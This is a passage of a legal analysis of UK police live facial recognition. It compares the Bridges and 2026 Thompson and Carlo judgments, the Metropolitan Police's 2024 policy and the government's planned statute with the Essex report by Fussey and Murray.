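A police force can fix these defects itself, because the judges held that its local policies can count as "law" for Article 8 if it publishes them. A chief constable cannot legislate, but a published policy can be accessible and limit officials' discretion, as the Convention test requires. The judges relied on *Munjaz v United Kingdom* (2012), in which the Strasbourg court accepted a high-security hospital's own policy on secluding patients. They also adopted Lord Sumption's condition that rules outside statute must operate within a framework of law and be enforceable. For South Wales Police, the Data Protection Act and the Surveillance Camera Code formed part of that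 framework.

### The other grounds of appeal

The judges had already found the deployments unlawful, so they did not need to consider proportionality, but they did so because they had heard full argument on it. Bridges's lawyers said that the Divisional Court should have counted the effect on everyone in the crowd. The judges replied that Bridges had complained about the use of LFR against him. They said that the effect on each of the other people in his position was just as negligible, and that weighing it was "not a question of simple multiplication". They accepted that a court may have to consider everyone affected when the challenge is to a general measure, such as a policy or a statute.

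The ruling on the impact assessment followed from the first ground. When the force assessed the risks to the public, it assumed it was complying with Article 8, so it had not dealt with the risks from officers' excessive discretion. The ground about the policy document failed largely because both deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force.

The equality ruling concerned public bodies' duty to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. One of its constables had reviewed 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias, though 208 of them (72%) were wrong, close to the 71% estimated for London. But he had no information about people who had passed without an alert, because the system had deleted their data, and the manufacturer would not disclose the details of its training data. The judges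 found that the force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was. They also found that having an officer check each match was no substitute, because people also misidentify strangers.

The Court of Appeal declared that the use of LFR on both days, and its continuing use, was not in accordance with the law. It did not order the force to stop. South Wales Police did not seek to appeal, according to the court's press summary.

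### How the Essex report compares

Fussey and Murray had thought it "highly possible" that a court would find police LFR unlawful without explicit authorisation in domestic law. No statute authorised LFR, and a court did find its use unlawful, but the lack of a statute was not the reason. The Divisional Court rejected the argument that the police needed a statute, and Bridges did not pursue that argument on appeal.

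Their narrower conclusion, that implicit authority was inadequate when "coupled with" a lack of clear published guidance, is much closer to what the Court of Appeal decided. The timing is also similar, since South Wales Police published its operating procedures in November 2018, after both deployments. But the Welsh documents would have failed even if they had been published earlier, because they left too much to individual officers.

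Fussey and Murray set a stricter standard for watchlists than the Court of Appeal did. They thought each group of "wanted" people probably needed its own justification, while the court accepted the categories "wanted on suspicion" and "wanted on warrant". The London watchlists might therefore have avoided the court's objection to the Welsh ones, at least if the Met had kept to those two categories. The Met would still have needed a rule about where it could use the cameras.

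The report and the judgments differ most on necessity. Fussey and Murray had criticised the Met's written justification, whereas both courts looked at what the deployments achieved and how little they affected Bridges. Nobody had stopped him, and the software had not mistaken him for anyone. The judgments therefore offer little guidance on people like the 14 whom officers in London stopped and found not to be the person on the watchlist.

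### Whether a better policy is enough

The appeal judgment also supports a reading much less favourable to the case for legislation. The judges identified two gaps in the force's policies, said that published policies can count as law and never suggested that only Parliament could fill the gaps. They thought it might be prudent for the Home Secretary to amend the national code so that forces' policies were consistent, but left open whether the rules had to be national. On this reading, a force that filled both gaps could keep using live facial recognition under its common law powers.

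This describes the decision more accurately than the claim that LFR needs a statute. But the decision covered only one force's open use of temporary cameras with almost immediate deletion. Bridges's lawyers asked the judges to consider what would happen if the police connected LFR to the country's CCTV network and could follow a person from place to place. The judges declined, saying that courts could deal with other uses if they arose. They also did not say how detailed a policy must be, because they did not want to be "unduly prescriptive". A force could satisfy the judges on paper with criteria so broad that officers kept most of their discretion. Thompson and Carlo later made this complaint about the Met's policy of September 2024.

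## The 2026 Metropolitan Police case and the plan for a statute

On 23 February 2024, LFR cameras near London Bridge station flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in areas affected by violence. The software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm. Holgate and Farbey (2026) write in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they checked police records on his brother.

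Big Brother Watch describes a harsher encounter. It says officers held Thompson for more than 20 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and looked for scars and tattoos, even though he had shown them several identity documents. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, saw the stop. In May 2024 she and Thompson applied for judicial review of the Met's use of LFR.

The claimants first challenged the policy in force when officers stopped Thompson, arguing that it did too little to limit who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The Met asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed that policy. It accepted that some passages were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended. On 11 September 2024 it published a replacement, and the claimants amended their case to challenge that instead. They dropped the claims about the old policy in December 2024, and the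 Met paid Thompson a settlement. No court therefore judged the rules the Met had followed since it began using LFR routinely in January 2020.

Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the change of policy, but the Met had decided on 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the claim, to hold a review. The lawsuit may still have influenced the review's result.

### The September 2024 policy

The new policy allows LFR in three situations, which it calls use cases, and forbids it in any other.

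| Use case | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| A: crime and missing-person hotspots | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | For crime: suspects in the hotspot's main types of offence, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and some people under court orders or public protection arrangements. For missing persons: everyone the Met is trying to find |
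| B: security operations | In or near critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat | Among others, people with terrorism convictions, suspects who may threaten public safety, people wanted by the courts and people banned from the area |
| C: specific intelligence | A place where an eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing or vulnerable people and some victims of serious crime |

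The Met used LFR under the second use case at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November. The court case was mainly about crime hotspots.

A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. To find these areas, the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres between opposite corners. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, and takes account of the neighbouring hexagons.

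An officer who wants to use LFR must apply in writing, with assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. A group chaired by a deputy assistant commissioner decides which hotspots get the equipment. A separate authorising officer must then consider whether the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefits justify the interference with people's rights. The authorising officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. Named commanders supervise the operation, and one of them can stop it at any time. Under the policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain someone.

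These rules are much fuller than the documents Fussey and Murray read in 2019, but they do not adopt the seriousness threshold that Fussey and Murray suggested. The offences that can put a suspect on a hotspot watchlist include theft, damage to property and immigration offences. Big Brother Watch says the Met removed broad categories such as "victims" and people at "risk of harm", but some victims and vulnerable people remain eligible under the third use case.

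The watchlists are also much longer. The largest in the trials the researchers observed had 2,401 people on it. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that oversees equality law, analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 and found an average of 15,537. The cameras scanned about 1.7 million faces, or 13,000 per deployment. Positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or roughly nine people per deployment.

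The software had become far more accurate by then. In Fussey and Murray's study, 64% of the alerts that led to a completed identity check were false. From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of 2024 was false, and there were 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025.

### Why the policy passed

Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Everyone agreed that the policy was public and readable, so the dispute was about foreseeability. The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, who had also represented Ed Bridges, argued that officers had too much discretion over where to put the cameras.

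The judges replied that breadth alone does not make a power unlawful. Its lawfulness depends on whether rules govern how officers use it, or whether officers can in practice set its scope as they wish. They contrasted the policy with the police power in *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), a Strasbourg case about stop and search under terrorism law. Officers in that case could search someone on a "hunch", without needing any suspicion, and their guidance covered how to carry out a search but not when to do so.

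Squires said officers could rely on hunches because the Met let them identify hotspots from "operational experience" as well as from crime data and intelligence. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's accumulated knowledge. They noted that this experience must still indicate that crime in the area is in the top quarter, which gives officers a specific question to answer.

His main argument was that nothing tied the people on a watchlist to the place where the police looked for them. A man who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a list for cameras in the north-east. The judges found some link, because some suspects can be listed only if their alleged offence is one of the main types in the hotspot where the cameras are used. But the Met's barrister, Anya Proops, accepted that there is no such link for suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and offenders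 under public protection arrangements.

For those people, the judges relied on the other limits in the policy. They also reasoned, much as the Divisional Court had in *Bridges*, that if a watchlist can include some people, adding others makes "no more or less intrusion" on the rights of the innocent. This is hard to reconcile with evidence earlier in their judgment. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the Met's software in 2023, found a false match rate of about 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people and 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The Met has since raised its matching threshold, which reduces errors, but a longer watchlist still makes passers-by more likely to be stopped by mistake.

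The claimants also tried to show how little the hotspot rule excludes. Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, estimated that the Met could treat 47% of its area as crime hotspots and reach another 38% through access routes, a total of 85%. When the Met objected that this included back gardens and the Thames, he limited his calculation to roads and paths and got 62%. In the Met's model, hotspots covered 25% of London and the parts where it could place cameras covered 7.6%. Part of the gap may come from the definition, which lets an area qualify on either its crime rate or how fast that rate is rising, so more than a quarter of London could qualify. The Met's evidence instead described a single score combining the two.

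The judges did not decide who was right. They refused to admit Utley's reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful or arbitrary. This follows from the quality-of-law test they applied, but it makes passing that test less reassuring, because a clear rule that permits cameras almost everywhere could pass. Anyone objecting to the rule's reach would have to argue that it was disproportionate.

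They also accepted the Met's evidence that a place is not a hotspot simply because it is crowded. Cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush scanned about 97 faces a minute on one day in November 2024, while those at Thornton Heath scanned fewer than nine a minute that September. Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern would not qualify as hotspots.

Squires dismissed the policy's section on proportionality as a restatement of the law. The judges disagreed because the section gives officers practical examples, such as the greater privacy people expect near a clinic or a school. Under the policy, LFR is also less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, which gives the number of people affected more weight than the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*.

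Holgate and Farbey concluded that neither of the *Bridges* defects, nor "anything like them", was present. Panopticon's *AI and Policing* points out that the Met had the advantage of being able to read the earlier judgment and write its policy to fit. Panopticon is a blog by barristers at 11KBW, the chambers of two of the Met's three barristers in the case.

### What the claimants did not argue

Squires accepted that the Met had the legal power to use LFR and adopt a policy for it. He did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that its use was unjustified. The claimants raised no issue under the public sector equality duty, on which Bridges had won, and they had already withdrawn their case against the earlier policy. The judges said several times that they could decide only the question in front of them.

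Because of the first concession, the status of Fussey and Murray's objection to the common law is the same as it was after *Bridges*. Holgate and Farbey summarised the Divisional Court's analysis in *Bridges* and noted that the claimants did not dispute it. Their judgment gives that analysis some further support, but they did not have to test it against opposing arguments.

The court properly tested the Met's use of LFR against the quality-of-law requirement, and the Met passed. The 2024 policy supplies the published guidance whose absence was central to Fussey and Murray's narrower conclusion. The ruling is much harder to reconcile with their broader suggestion that police use of LFR might be unlawful without explicit authorisation. The judges also noted that the Strasbourg court had left the question of legal basis open in *S and Marper* and *Catt*, so these two cases give Fussey and Murray's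 argument less support.

The 2026 judges did not consider necessity, so it remains as untested for anyone in Thompson's position as it was after *Bridges*. This is the main reservation William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, raises in his commentary for the legal blog Inforrm. He calls the claimants' submissions "surprisingly narrow" and refers readers to Murray's views on the point.

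Page also thinks the claimants missed an opportunity on discrimination. They suggested that the Met might use LFR disproportionately in areas with many ethnic minority residents, but the judges said Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" this. The judges accepted that a discriminatory policy could fail the quality-of-law test, so a claimant with proper evidence could try again. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues count five issues in all that the judges noted but the claimants had not properly pleaded.

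The reuse of watchlists was one of the issues the judges left undecided. The Met's records showed lists of identical length at different places, and the judges agreed that the force may have used the same list twice. If it did, officers may not have chosen the names for each deployment as the policy requires. But the judges treated this as a question about how the Met applied the policy, and the claimants had not challenged its application.

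### The Commission and *Glukhin*

The Equality and Human Rights Commission intervened in writing. It accepted that responsible use of LFR can help prevent crime, but asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive the technology is. The level of intrusion mattered because, under *Bridges*, a more intrusive measure needs more precise rules. The Commission's lawyers said LFR now enables "mass surveillance", and in its evidence the Commission called for a stronger justification for using LFR at protests.

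The judges were not persuaded that anything significant had changed since *Bridges*. They repeated the Divisional Court's comparison of live facial recognition with taking a photograph, although they acknowledged that the Court of Appeal had considered the technology more intrusive than CCTV. They declined to speculate about permanent cameras, even though the Met had already installed some in Croydon.

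They did not mention *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the Strasbourg court ruled against Russia over its use of facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester. This probably made little difference to the result. The Strasbourg court doubted that the Russian rules were good enough, but it decided the case on necessity, which Thompson and Carlo did not raise. Russia had also targeted a man because of his protest, whereas the Met's policy requires officers to consider whether LFR will discourage protest. *Glukhin* would be more useful to someone challenging a particular deployment at a demonstration.

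After the ruling, Thompson said he planned to appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. No later decision on the appeal appears to be on public record. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the court had been clear that the force's use of LFR was lawful. His claim is broader than the ruling, which was about whether the policy's rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

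### The government's plan to legislate

The government was considering a new law while the case was under way. Its consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and drew 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government did not treat these responses as representative of public opinion, but it also had a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

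The government announced on 4 November 2026, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), that it intends to create a statutory framework with "specific powers and obligations" for the police and other public bodies that use these technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing regulators.

The planned statute looks like the explicit legal basis that Fussey and Murray found missing, but how well it matches will depend on the drafting. A general power to use "biometric technologies" would be explicit but could still leave the police to decide much of what Fussey and Murray wanted set out in law. The proposed regulator would also be stronger than the Surveillance Camera Commissioner of 2019, who had no powers of sanction. In extreme cases, it could seek an injunction to stop a force from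 using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The Home Office also promised a law that would let the police use LFR only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area". In *Bridges*, Squires had asked for a similar but stricter test, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be there, and neither court thought it essential. With 15,000 people on a watchlist, officers could almost always believe that one of them might walk past. But if the rule applied to each person on the list, it would exclude the man from south-west London unless the police had some reason to look for him in the north-east.

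The government's stated reason for planning a statute is that the existing requirements form a "patchwork" and need to be clear and consistent. It has not said that police use of LFR is currently unlawful. When it opened the consultation, the Home Office said the rules did not give the police the confidence to use LFR on a much larger scale, or consistently give the public confidence that the police would use it responsibly. Computer Weekly reported its admission that an ordinary person would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and detailed documents from individual forces to understand the legal basis. The department had for years called the same framework "comprehensive". It has now accepted much of Fussey and Murray's practical complaint about clarity, but has not conceded that the law fails the Convention test.

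The new framework is also meant to help the police adopt more of the technology. The government has put £11 million into tripling the number of LFR vans available to forces in England and Wales. A clearer legal basis could therefore lead to many more scans. The police would still have to justify those scans under Fussey and Murray's separate argument about necessity.

The new rules are to be in the Police Reform Bill, but no bill had reached Parliament by 17 November 2026, when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, issued his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Webster welcomed the prospect of "a clear legal basis" but said the plan lacked detail. He asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which in a code of practice, and how the law would measure necessity and proportionality.

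### Whether to stop in the meantime

Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using LFR until Parliament has legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The case for a pause is that the police are expanding LFR before Parliament has decided its limits, and cameras are harder to remove once in place. The April ruling makes it difficult to argue that the law already requires a pause, at least for deployments that follow the 2024 policy. Rowley wants to carry on, saying that LFR works, that the public supports it and that ministers should avoid over-regulating it. If he is right that it works, a pause would mean losing arrests like the 173 that the Croydon pilot led to, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap.

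In June 2026 the Met planned to expand its use of live facial recognition by mounting cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, after the six-month pilot in Croydon.
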